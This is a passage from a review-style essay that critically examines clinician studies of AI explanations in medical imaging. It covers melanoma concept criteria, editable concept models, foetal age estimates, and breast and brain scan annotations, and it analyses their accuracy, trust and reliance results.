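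Clinicians may be able to handle more concepts than lay people can. A radiologist who already looks for ten signs on every X-ray can compare them with the AI's list much faster than a lay person can search for ten unfamiliar ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect their recognition results to hold regardless of what people know about machine learning, but they did not test people with expert knowledge of the images.

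People with expertise don't always use the edit function. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 7 of 12 participants with dermatology training changed at least one concept, compared with 23 of 52 lay people playing Blackjack. Clinicians at work may also have less reason to look for mistakes than Bogani and colleagues' participants, who saw a wrong label on two items in ten, had read a warning against trusting the AI blindly, and could win £5 for being among the most accurate.

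## Clinician studies of systems that name clinical findings

The largest clinician test of named findings is the reader study that Chanda and colleagues ran on their melanoma system in 2022. In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under different kinds of support. The 116 participants who finished Chanda's study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one nurse consultant specialising in skin cancer screening.

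Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images (seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat) three times. In the first phase, they worked without AI. They chose a diagnosis, picked the criteria that supported it from a list, and marked where each one appeared on the lesion. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the images again with the system's label on the screen. After at least another two weeks, they diagnosed them a third time, with both the label and the criteria the system had detected, which were named in words and outlined on the lesion. Nobody told them the images were the same.

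| | No AI | Label only | Label and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The label alone raised balanced accuracy by six points. Adding the criteria raised it by less than one more point, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.34). With the criteria, 52 clinicians did better than with the label alone, 34 did worse and 30 scored the same. The system's own balanced accuracy was 81 per cent, so the clinicians as a group would have done better in both phases by copying its labels.

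Clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often when the criteria appeared. Agreement rose more on the cases the system got wrong, by about five points, but that rise was not significant, and the data fit anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The overall figures imply that agreement on the cases it got right rose by about two points, from 80 to 82 per cent. With or without the criteria, clinicians rejected wrong labels at a little under twice the rate of right ones. By the team-accuracy formula, they would have had to reject wrong labels at more than four times the rate of right ones to beat a system that is right 81 per cent of the time.

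Clinicians may have made some of the same mistakes in the first phase, but Chanda and colleagues report agreement rather than how often clinicians switched.

Balanced accuracy also does not capture part of the clinical decision. Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", and the analysis treated both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who mistook a melanoma for a nevus but wanted it removed therefore scored no better than one who would have left it in place, even though a pathologist could then have found the cancer in the removed tissue.

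The clearest effects were on the ratings. Chanda and colleagues report that the criteria raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system's decisions by 18 per cent, both highly significant. The average ratings imply smaller increases of 3 or 4 per cent, with confidence rising from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The published figures are apparently averages of the percentage change on each image, which gives extra weight to rises from a low rating. For example, if one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average +25.

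Clinicians' trust also barely differed with the strength of the system's evidence. In the third phase, the display distinguished criteria with strong evidence from those with weaker evidence. Trust averaged 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none.

### Whether clinicians and the system saw the same findings

Clinicians had picked their own criteria in the first phase, so Chanda and colleagues could compare them with the system's. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared criteria divided by the combined length of the two lists. For example, if one list has grey patterns and black dots, and the other has grey patterns, thick lines and white lines, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

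The average overlap in criteria was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion. Chanda and colleagues describe the system as strongly aligned with clinicians because it differed from them about as much as they differed from one another. But both averages are low, and the median for pairs of clinicians was close to zero, so about half of the pairs had no criterion in common.

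Disagreement between dermatologists about which criteria a lesion shows is a problem for the argument that findings are easier to check than a diagnosis. A dermatologist who rejects the system's "grey patterns" may simply have a different idea of what counts as grey.

The disagreement is probably smaller than the numbers indicate, though. Clinicians chose the criteria that explained their diagnosis, and one who didn't choose "black dots" might still have agreed that they were present if the system had pointed them out. The list also has separate criteria for melanomas and nevi, so two clinicians who gave opposite diagnoses would have chosen mostly different criteria. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, their overlap was 0.46.

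The system's criteria also come from annotators who already knew the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues gave their 14 annotators each lesion's biopsy-confirmed diagnosis and asked them to select the features that explained it. An annotator who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may see grey in it more readily than a dermatologist who is still deciding.

Clinicians trusted the system slightly more when its criteria matched theirs. In cases where clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and overlap in criteria was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ranks of the trust ratings. Panousis and Marcos found a correlation of 0.94 between trust and correct concepts, but they compared averages for whole models, which removes most of the noise in individual ratings.

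The correlation was weak overall, but it differed between the two diagnoses, at 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for nevi. The system's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a label for a mole that resembles a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. The label is also hardly a finding, because a dermatologist has to decide that a lesion isn't a melanoma before deciding that it only resembles one.

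Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy tended to gain more from the criteria, although the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the label alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the criteria. This fits the idea that a finding helps only people who can recognise it, and is a reason to avoid giving general practitioners a display designed for specialists.

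### The eye-tracking study

A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's label alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the label and an explanation. There was no phase without AI. A webcam tracked the eye movements of 51 participants, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

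The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the label and 82.7 per cent with the explanation (p = 0.013). Each image counted for 6.25 percentage points, so the 2.8-point gain equals, on average, less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. As before, the group did worse than the system alone, which scored 86.5 per cent on the test set from which the images were taken.

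The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. With the label alone, dermatologists made an average of 14.2 fixations on cases where they agreed with the system and 19.6 where they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The explanations therefore did not reduce visual effort, though part of the increase may come from the extra text and outlines on the screen.

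A difficult lesion could cause both the disagreement and the longer looking, so the disagreement itself may not explain the extra time. Still, the pattern matches what clinicians said in the HIV interviews. It also has the same drawback, because dermatologists give less scrutiny to mistakes they share with the system.

The eye-tracking data also suggest roughly where the gain in accuracy came from. Among the 753 cases analysed, disagreements with the system fell from 109 to 95 when the explanation appeared, so agreement rose by 1.9 percentage points. If agreement rose by the same amount among all 76 dermatologists, about 2.3 of the 2.8 percentage points gained in accuracy came from following right labels more often, and only about 0.5 from rejecting more wrong ones. Most of the improvement would then come from less under-reliance, as it did among the active users in the sparrow experiment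 by Bogani and colleagues.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain when the 2022 experiment had not. The new system was more accurate, participants only had to give a diagnosis, and the display showed only the most confident explanation. They say the 2022 display showed every predicted explanation, including those with low confidence. But according to the earlier paper's methods section, that display was selective too, so the two displays differed less than Chanda and colleagues say.

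Judging from the published p-values, the difference between a gain of 0.9 points and one of 2.8 could easily be due to chance. The new study also found no link between experience and benefit, but it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, whereas the earlier one measured it by how often participants said they used dermoscopy.

### Practice effects and a separate diagnosis

In both studies, all participants saw the label alone first and then the label with findings, on the same images in the same order. Any benefit from practice, or from a second look at a lesion, therefore counts as a benefit of the findings. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology research to argue that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That answers the concern about memory for particular lesions, but people can also get better at using the system or at the task. Boredom could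 instead hide a real benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have been more diligent in one phase than in the other.

A crossover design, in which a randomly chosen half of the dermatologists saw the explained version first, would control for the practice effect. Including a group that saw the label alone twice would allow a direct measurement of it. Without either, it is unclear how much of the 2.8 points came from the explanations. The same doubt applies to the six points that the label appeared to add in 2022, because the unaided phase always came first and also required clinicians to select and mark criteria.

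The revised model raises a different doubt because its criteria no longer determine the diagnosis, as they do in the original system through the two-criteria rule. The original system could learn only from images with annotated criteria, which limited its accuracy. To use unannotated images as well, Chanda and colleagues gave the new model separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. An image without annotated criteria trains only the diagnosis output.

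The methods section describes no step that computes the diagnosis from the criteria. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the image, so they are likely to be related, but the diagnosis no longer depends on the criteria shown on the screen. MedCBR, the breast cancer system described earlier, separates the diagnosis from the findings in the same way. Under the original rule, a dermatologist who saw "melanoma" with "grey patterns" but found no grey would have a reason to recount the criteria. With the new model, they would know that the finding was wrong but could only guess whether the diagnosis was wrong too.

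The study that found a gain in accuracy therefore tested a label with a finding predicted alongside it, not a concept bottleneck model. The gain is no less useful to a dermatologist because, as Fok and Weld's argument implies, a finding can draw attention to a relevant part of the lesion even if the model did not use that finding to reach its diagnosis. But a hospital could not use the result as evidence that the diagnosis must be computed from the findings.

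### Letting dermatologists edit the findings

Furby and colleagues tested a real concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change each one with a slider. Half of them also saw heat maps. The model was right on 88 per cent of its test images, but on only seven of the ten in the study.

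Seven participants made 93 changes across 32 of the 120 cases, and two of them made almost 60 of the changes. Furby and colleagues classify 48 of the changes as corrections, in which the participant moved a slider once to a clear "present" or "absent". The other 45 were repeated or partial movements, which suggest participants were exploring how the model responded. Only 14 changes altered the label.

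Participants gave the same diagnosis as the model's first label in 66 per cent of the cases where they changed a concept (21 of 32) and in 82 per cent of the other cases (72 of 88). Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped people match their trust to the model's true accuracy of 70 per cent, while those who left the sliders alone trusted the model too much.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a user can agree with a model exactly as often as it is right and still agree on the wrong cases, as an earlier example showed. The cause may also run the other way, because a dermatologist who disagrees with a label has more reason to move the sliders. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

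The seven people who edited were right on 78.6 per cent of their cases, and the five who didn't were right on 78.0 per cent. These results don't show that the people who edited relied on the system more appropriately.

Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose by almost 13 points after the edits, to 78 per cent. That figure counts a match with any label the model gave, including labels that appeared only while the participant was experimenting. Agreement with the model's final label was 66 per cent, the same as with its first label.

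The edited concepts tended to be at least as accurate as before, but the model's labels mostly did not improve. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections on knee X-rays had a very different result. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the dermatologists gave weight to different concepts. A dermatologist who corrects the findings that matter clinically may be changing inputs that the model barely uses. A simulation can avoid this problem by correcting the most useful concepts first.

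Bogani and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison groups that worked without AI, saw only the label, or saw concepts they couldn't edit. Participants were right on 78 per cent of cases and the model on 70 per cent, but the dermatologists might have done as well without AI. The experiment is more useful for seeing how clinicians use the sliders than for testing whether the sliders help.

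Furby and colleagues ran a larger experiment with lay people that did include some of these groups. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, the first without AI. A model then suggested moves. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide. Half of the players had an accurate model, and half had one that misread some cards. The researchers split each half into four groups of 13, each with a different display.

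With the accurate model, players who saw only its suggestion made the right move 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for those who also saw the concepts. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. The improvement across both models was significant, again on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts added no significant improvement. Among players who could edit the less accurate model's concepts, those who did so made the right move 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who didn't, but players chose whether to edit, so the difference may not be due to editing. With the accurate model, those who edited did slightly worse than those who didn't.

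Unlike the dermatologists, the Blackjack players agreed with the model's label more often after editing (83 per cent) than before (77 per cent). Furby and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists used the model as a second opinion, while players who were unsure of the right move followed it. They consider this a concern if non-experts use such systems. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders are a confusing way to edit facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

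### Evidence from other specialties

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed AI explanations. Only six studies used concept-based explanations, while 37 used heat maps and other methods that score how much each input influenced the model. The review covers only medical images, so it leaves out systems that work from patient records, as many in intensive care do.

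The largest of the concept studies, by Bashir and colleagues, involved 46 clinicians and scans of foetal growth at six hospitals. The system explained its output using anatomical landmarks and image quality, and clinicians judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. This is encouraging for a tool in a realistic setting, but usefulness ratings don't measure whether the clinicians made better decisions.

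Hamm and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions in a study of seven readers of prostate MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, an interactive display of concepts had positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes what appears to be the same model, with an AUC of 0.89, and reports that non-experts read scans 58 seconds faster with it. If checking named findings can save time, clinicians lose one of their main reasons to skip the check. But seven readers is a very small sample, and the review automatically rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

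More worryingly, Gallée and colleagues found that explanations made six clinicians more confident in a model's predictions whether those predictions were right or wrong. The explanations gave scores for named attributes and showed prototypes, which are typical examples from the training data. The clinicians' accuracy improved when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, as with the "persuasive concepts" in the earlier invented example.

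The study with the strongest design outside dermatology is a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Different radiologists saw different displays, so practice could not favour one display as it could in the melanoma studies. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main analysis because the researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of generating them with a model. However, the use of hand-designed explanations also means that the result can't easily be attributed to a faulty explanation method.

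The review concludes that concept-based explanations show promise, and one small study it cites found that five gastroenterologists preferred them to heat maps. Its search ran to November 2025, but its references omit both melanoma reader studies and the study by Furby and colleagues. Its favourable conclusion therefore does not take into account the largest experiment on concept-based explanations, which found no significant gain in accuracy.

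Developers are still producing new concept models faster than anyone tests them with clinicians. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes models for breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. Correcting the concepts raised the AUC by 0.011, 0.034 and 0.139 respectively, but the corrections were made by a program supplied in advance with information about which concepts were wrong. The paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work. For chest X-rays, a radiologist rated the explanations from XpertXAI. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) compares XpertXAI with a new model built on a radiologist's table of how strongly each finding is associated with each disease. In both cases, the radiologist's role was to help design or judge the model, not to diagnose patients with it.

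### What the designs can separate

The table compares the four experiments that recorded diagnostic decisions and whose designs are clear enough to set side by side.

| Study | Clinicians | Cases each | Displays | Who saw what | Effect of adding findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2022 experiment | 116 | 15 | no AI; label; label and criteria | everyone saw all three, in that order | accuracy up 0.9 points, not significant |
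| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | 76 | 16 | label; label and one explanation | everyone saw both, in that order | accuracy up 2.8 points, significant |
| Furby and colleagues, dermatology | 12 | 10 | label and editable concepts, with or without heat maps | two separate groups | not measurable, as everyone saw concepts |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, mammography | 92 | 30 on average | included heat maps, alone or with numerical attributes | separate groups | no reduction in over-reliance on wrong suggestions |

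None of the four studies can isolate the effect of naming a finding. In the melanoma studies, the name always came with an outline on the lesion, and the 2022 study also stated how strong the evidence was. An outline without a name might have helped just as much. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test the parts separately.

Small samples are another obstacle. By the usual calculation, an experiment in which every clinician uses both displays needs about 95 clinicians to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the eye-tracking study. Furby and colleagues had 12 and divided them between two displays.

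The shortage is worse for cases where the system is wrong, which matter most to the argument for concepts. If the system is 81 per cent accurate, a clinician who judges 15 images sees only about three wrong labels. The 2022 experiment therefore could not establish whether the criteria made clinicians more likely to accept the system's mistakes, even with 116 participants. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many decisions on wrong labels. Researchers can collect these decisions more easily by choosing images that the system misclassifies, but clinicians may then notice that it is often wrong and become more sceptical than they would be at work.

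## Clinician studies of heat maps, similar cases and other explanations

In the two melanoma studies, adding named criteria to the label raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by about one percentage point in one study and about three in the other. Whether that gain justifies the work of annotating concepts depends partly on how much other explanations add. Heat maps and similar-case displays need no annotated concepts, and researchers have tested heat maps with clinicians far more often.

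### Estimating a foetus's age from similar images

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The foetuses were between 13 and 42 weeks old. Each clinician judged 65 images three times, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do. They therefore had more reason than usual to defer to the model.

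The model compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images and uses the similarities to choose an age range of about two weeks. The explanation showed some of those matches, with heat maps and boxes marking the matching regions. On average, four matches accounted for 80 per cent of the model's reasoning. The instructions described this as "this looks like that", but the display did not specify what the matching regions had in common.

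| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not applicable | 3.3 | 3.0 |

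The model's estimate cut the average error by almost eight days. The explanation cut it by another 1.4 days, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.6). That test treated the two stages as if they involved different people. A paired test on the ten participants' published changes gives a p-value of about 0.35, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the explanations helped. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians, like the dermatologists, would have done better by copying it.

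None of the changes in reliance from the second stage to the third was significant. With explanations, clinicians ignored a better estimate (under-reliance) about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one (over-reliance).

Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly when the explanations appeared (p = 0.014), though some of that rise may come from seeing the images for the third time. But their trust in the model may have fallen. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was close to significant. Participants were also less comfortable with using such algorithms in their own practice at the end of the study than at the start (3.5 compared with 4.3, p = 0.046).

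### Who gained from the explanations

The average change was small, but some individual changes were large. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Nicolson and colleagues individually describe how far five of the clinicians agreed with the model, and the table shows these five.

| Participant | Agreement with estimate alone | Agreement with explanation added | Change in average error | View of the explanations |
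|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days better | showed where the model was looking and improved trust |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days better | showed where to look, but was sometimes "completely off" |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.1 days better | helped |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days worse | not very useful, since proof of accuracy is enough |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days worse | removed any interest in the model's estimates |

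Participant 8 had followed the model almost every time until the explanations appeared, then stopped looking at its estimates. The model was just as accurate as before, so in this case a poor explanation led the clinician to ignore good advice. Participant 6 held much the same view as Ghassemi and colleagues, who would put testing ahead of explanation.

Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not significantly predict who would gain. The only significant predictors were participants' opinions of the explanations, which the researchers collected after the last stage. Participants whose errors had shrunk tended to rate the explanations as helpful (r = −0.74). With ten people, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

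Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew when the explanations were helping them. The ratings could also reflect how persuasive participants found the explanations. Someone who finds an explanation convincing will tend to move towards the model's estimate, and this usually helped because the model was much more accurate than the participants. With a worse model, the same people might have rated the explanations just as highly and lost accuracy. Participant 0's results fit this account well, but participant 1 gained as much while agreeing with the model only slightly more often. Either way, a hospital would need to run a trial session before it could use the ratings to decide who should see explanations.

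Many of the complaints were about the format. One participant couldn't see why some explanations related to completely different stages of pregnancy. Another said the boxes were often unrelated to the test image, and some marked areas too obscured to analyse by eye. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and sonographers are used to reasoning from measurements and anatomical landmarks.

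Nicolson and colleagues therefore suggest looking for formats that clinicians respond to more uniformly, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines, before tailoring explanations to each user. Concept-based explanations are one candidate, but they may not solve the problem. Chanda and colleagues took their criteria from dermatologists' own vocabulary, and some clinicians still did worse with them than with the label alone.

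*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviews earlier interviews by Naiseh and colleagues that suggest two reasons why the same display can help one clinician and not another. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down. Others misunderstood the explanations or consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 practitioners assessing chemotherapy prescriptions, participants found similar examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. Several still said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

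### Adding more detail to the label

A more detailed explanation may be worse than a simple one. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested four displays with 28 clinicians involved in diagnosing breast cancer, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ten breast images in each condition as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. They began without AI, then saw the AI's label alone, then displays that added more and more detail. The averages below follow from the published statistical model.

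| Display | Correct diagnoses | Trust (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) | Perceived accuracy of the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Label and probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.89 | 2.72 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
| The same, with high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.72 | 2.79 |

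Clinicians did better with any of the displays than without AI. But their accuracy was about seven points lower with either display that showed the tumour's location than with the label alone, and both differences were significant. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The most detailed display was significantly harder to understand than the label alone, and clinicians took about 50% longer to decide with it. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four displays was the best.

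That conclusion is less secure because everyone saw the displays in the same order, from least to most detailed. If participants grew tired or bored, the explanations would have looked harmful. Each condition also had only ten images, so a seven-point difference is less than one image per clinician.

When the location first appeared, clinicians agreed with the AI about as much as they had with the label alone, but they were right less often. The location may have made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes in particular. If the images differed between conditions, the AI may also have made more mistakes on the images shown with the location.

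The scoring adds some uncertainty too. Rezaeian and colleagues asked for a separate diagnosis only when a clinician's agreement with the AI was below neutral. When agreement was above neutral, the researchers recorded the AI's diagnosis as the clinician's own, even if the clinician leaned only slightly towards it.

Explanations written by language models have not clearly improved accuracy either. According to Digital Health Insights, physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were not significantly more accurate with a language model's explanation than with the prediction alone, although their confidence better matched whether they were right.

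### Marking the place on a scan

A larger experiment on brain scans produced the most encouraging result. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested whether annotations help clinicians detect bleeding inside the skull. Their 125 participants, from ten countries, each reviewed 50 patients' CT scans in three separate sessions: one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Unlike the foetal and breast studies, this was a randomised crossover trial, so practice and tiredness were less likely to favour one display.

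*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices (other physicians and medical trainees). The AI's advice was right for 80 per cent of the cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For example, a clinician who diagnosed 80 per cent of these scans correctly without AI would have odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 7.36 to 1, or about 88 per cent correct.

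That figure compares correct annotated advice with no AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the prediction. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Participants, especially novices, also rated it more useful than the prediction alone. With correct annotated advice, they read each scan an average of 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

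The title's claim that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance depends partly on how often the AI was right. The AI gave 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A clinician who rejected one in ten of the right answers would get four scans wrong, as many as one who accepted four in ten of the wrong answers. Most useful clinical systems are also right much more often than wrong, so the result is still relevant to hospitals.

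*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and heart tracings. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the advice raised average accuracy by only two points. Ignoring the AI was a more common and more serious problem than following it too readily. If so, an explanation that only persuades clinicians to accept right answers has some value, as it did in the sparrow experiment and probably in the eye-tracking study of dermatologists.

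Annotations may be most useful to people who don't specialise in reading the images. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists reviewed chest X-rays. Annotations on correct advice improved the non-radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.042), while the radiologists' improvement was not significant (p = 0.12). These p-values are too close to show that the groups responded differently. Neither group became significantly more confident in its diagnoses. The analysis used only six cases, the radiologists were already right on most of them, and both groups were smaller than planned.

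In the 2022 melanoma experiment, by contrast, clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when the criteria appeared. A general physician can see from a mark on a scan where to look without knowing a specialist term. Marking the location may therefore work better for non-specialists than naming the finding, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Why counting studies misleads

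Two systematic reviews report more favourable results than most of these experiments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had mixed effects in two, while the other three found no effect or reached no conclusion. The review reports an increase in a majority of the studies, which is true only if the two mixed results count as increases.

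A 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues included 51 imaging studies. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured this directly, and improved decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that explanations usually have both effects.

Counting studies gives them all equal weight, regardless of size or quality. In the trust review, a study with two physicians counts as much as one with 295, and another study doesn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. The studies also measure several different things as "trust", including radiologists' confidence scores and physicians' intention to use an AI system.

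All five studies that found an increase in trust relied on clinicians' self-reports. In one, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Such opinions are weaker evidence of a change than trust ratings collected before and after clinicians see the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues collected ratings this way and found no significant change.

The imaging studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians. By the standard calculation, a study in which ten people use both displays has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect only if that effect is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. In the foetal age study that would be about 4.3 days, three times the improvement that Nicolson and colleagues observed. Small studies will therefore miss most modest benefits, and the studies that reach significance will tend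 to exaggerate them. Ud Din and colleagues rated 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because they were small.

Many studies also lack a condition in which clinicians see the AI's label without an explanation, so they can't separate the explanation's effect from the label's. Twenty of the 51 had no formal comparison. For effects on decisions, Ud Din and colleagues accept a comparison with either AI that gives no explanation or no AI. In one study they count as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map added. The prediction therefore accounts for 5.2 of the six percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heat maps, 31 per cent changed for the worse or were otherwise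 incorrect.

In the foetal age study, the average error fell from 23.5 days to 14.3, and the model's estimate alone accounted for 7.8 days of that 9.2-day drop. The same rule would still count the study as a success for explanations.

The heading "trust or confidence" causes a similar problem, since a study can count as positive if either one rises. In the foetal age study, confidence rose significantly but trust did not. Confidence in one's own answer also differs from trust in the system. A clinician may become more confident because the explanation has convinced them that the model is wrong.

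The better studies in the imaging review had less favourable results than the totals. Ud Din and colleagues rated eight as having a low risk of bias, including the neurosurgery study and the one by Rezaeian and colleagues. A third low-risk study, by far the closest to ordinary practice, gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heat maps while they interpreted chest X-rays for COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. None of these three studies found that explanations improved diagnosis. The fixed order in the breast cancer experiment remains a problem despite the low-risk rating.

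Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar examples and concepts support decisions better than heat maps do. Their strongest evidence for examples is a randomised experiment with 118 people, in which counterfactual images produced more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians. A chest X-ray study in the journal *Radiology*, reported by Euronews (2024), had contrary results. Physicians saw either highlighted regions or similar past cases. When the AI was right, highlighting raised accuracy to 92.8 per cent and shortened reading time.

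The closest comparison between concept explanations and heat maps comes from prostate MRI. Two studies, each with ten radiologists, found no benefit from heat maps, and in one the radiologists complained that the maps marked the wrong places. A small study by Hamm and colleagues had positive results with an interactive concept display on similar scans, but its design was different.

The measured gains in accuracy also don't show which of the two kinds of explanation helps more. Heat maps added 0.8 points for neurosurgeons, about as much as named criteria added in the first melanoma study and less than in the second. The tasks were different, and participants in all three studies saw the explanation last.

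## What explanations do when the AI is wrong

The melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues and the experiments by Bogani and colleagues included few wrong labels, so their results on the AI's mistakes are uncertain. Other researchers have designed experiments that focus on such mistakes.

### Arranging for the AI to be wrong

One method is to choose cases that the AI gets wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians read 16 patient descriptions. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one for eight patients and omitted it for the other eight.

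Researchers can also write the advice themselves. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients and received advice that doctors on the research team had classed as safe or unsafe. In a pilot test, other doctors' judgements matched that classification 93 per cent of the time.

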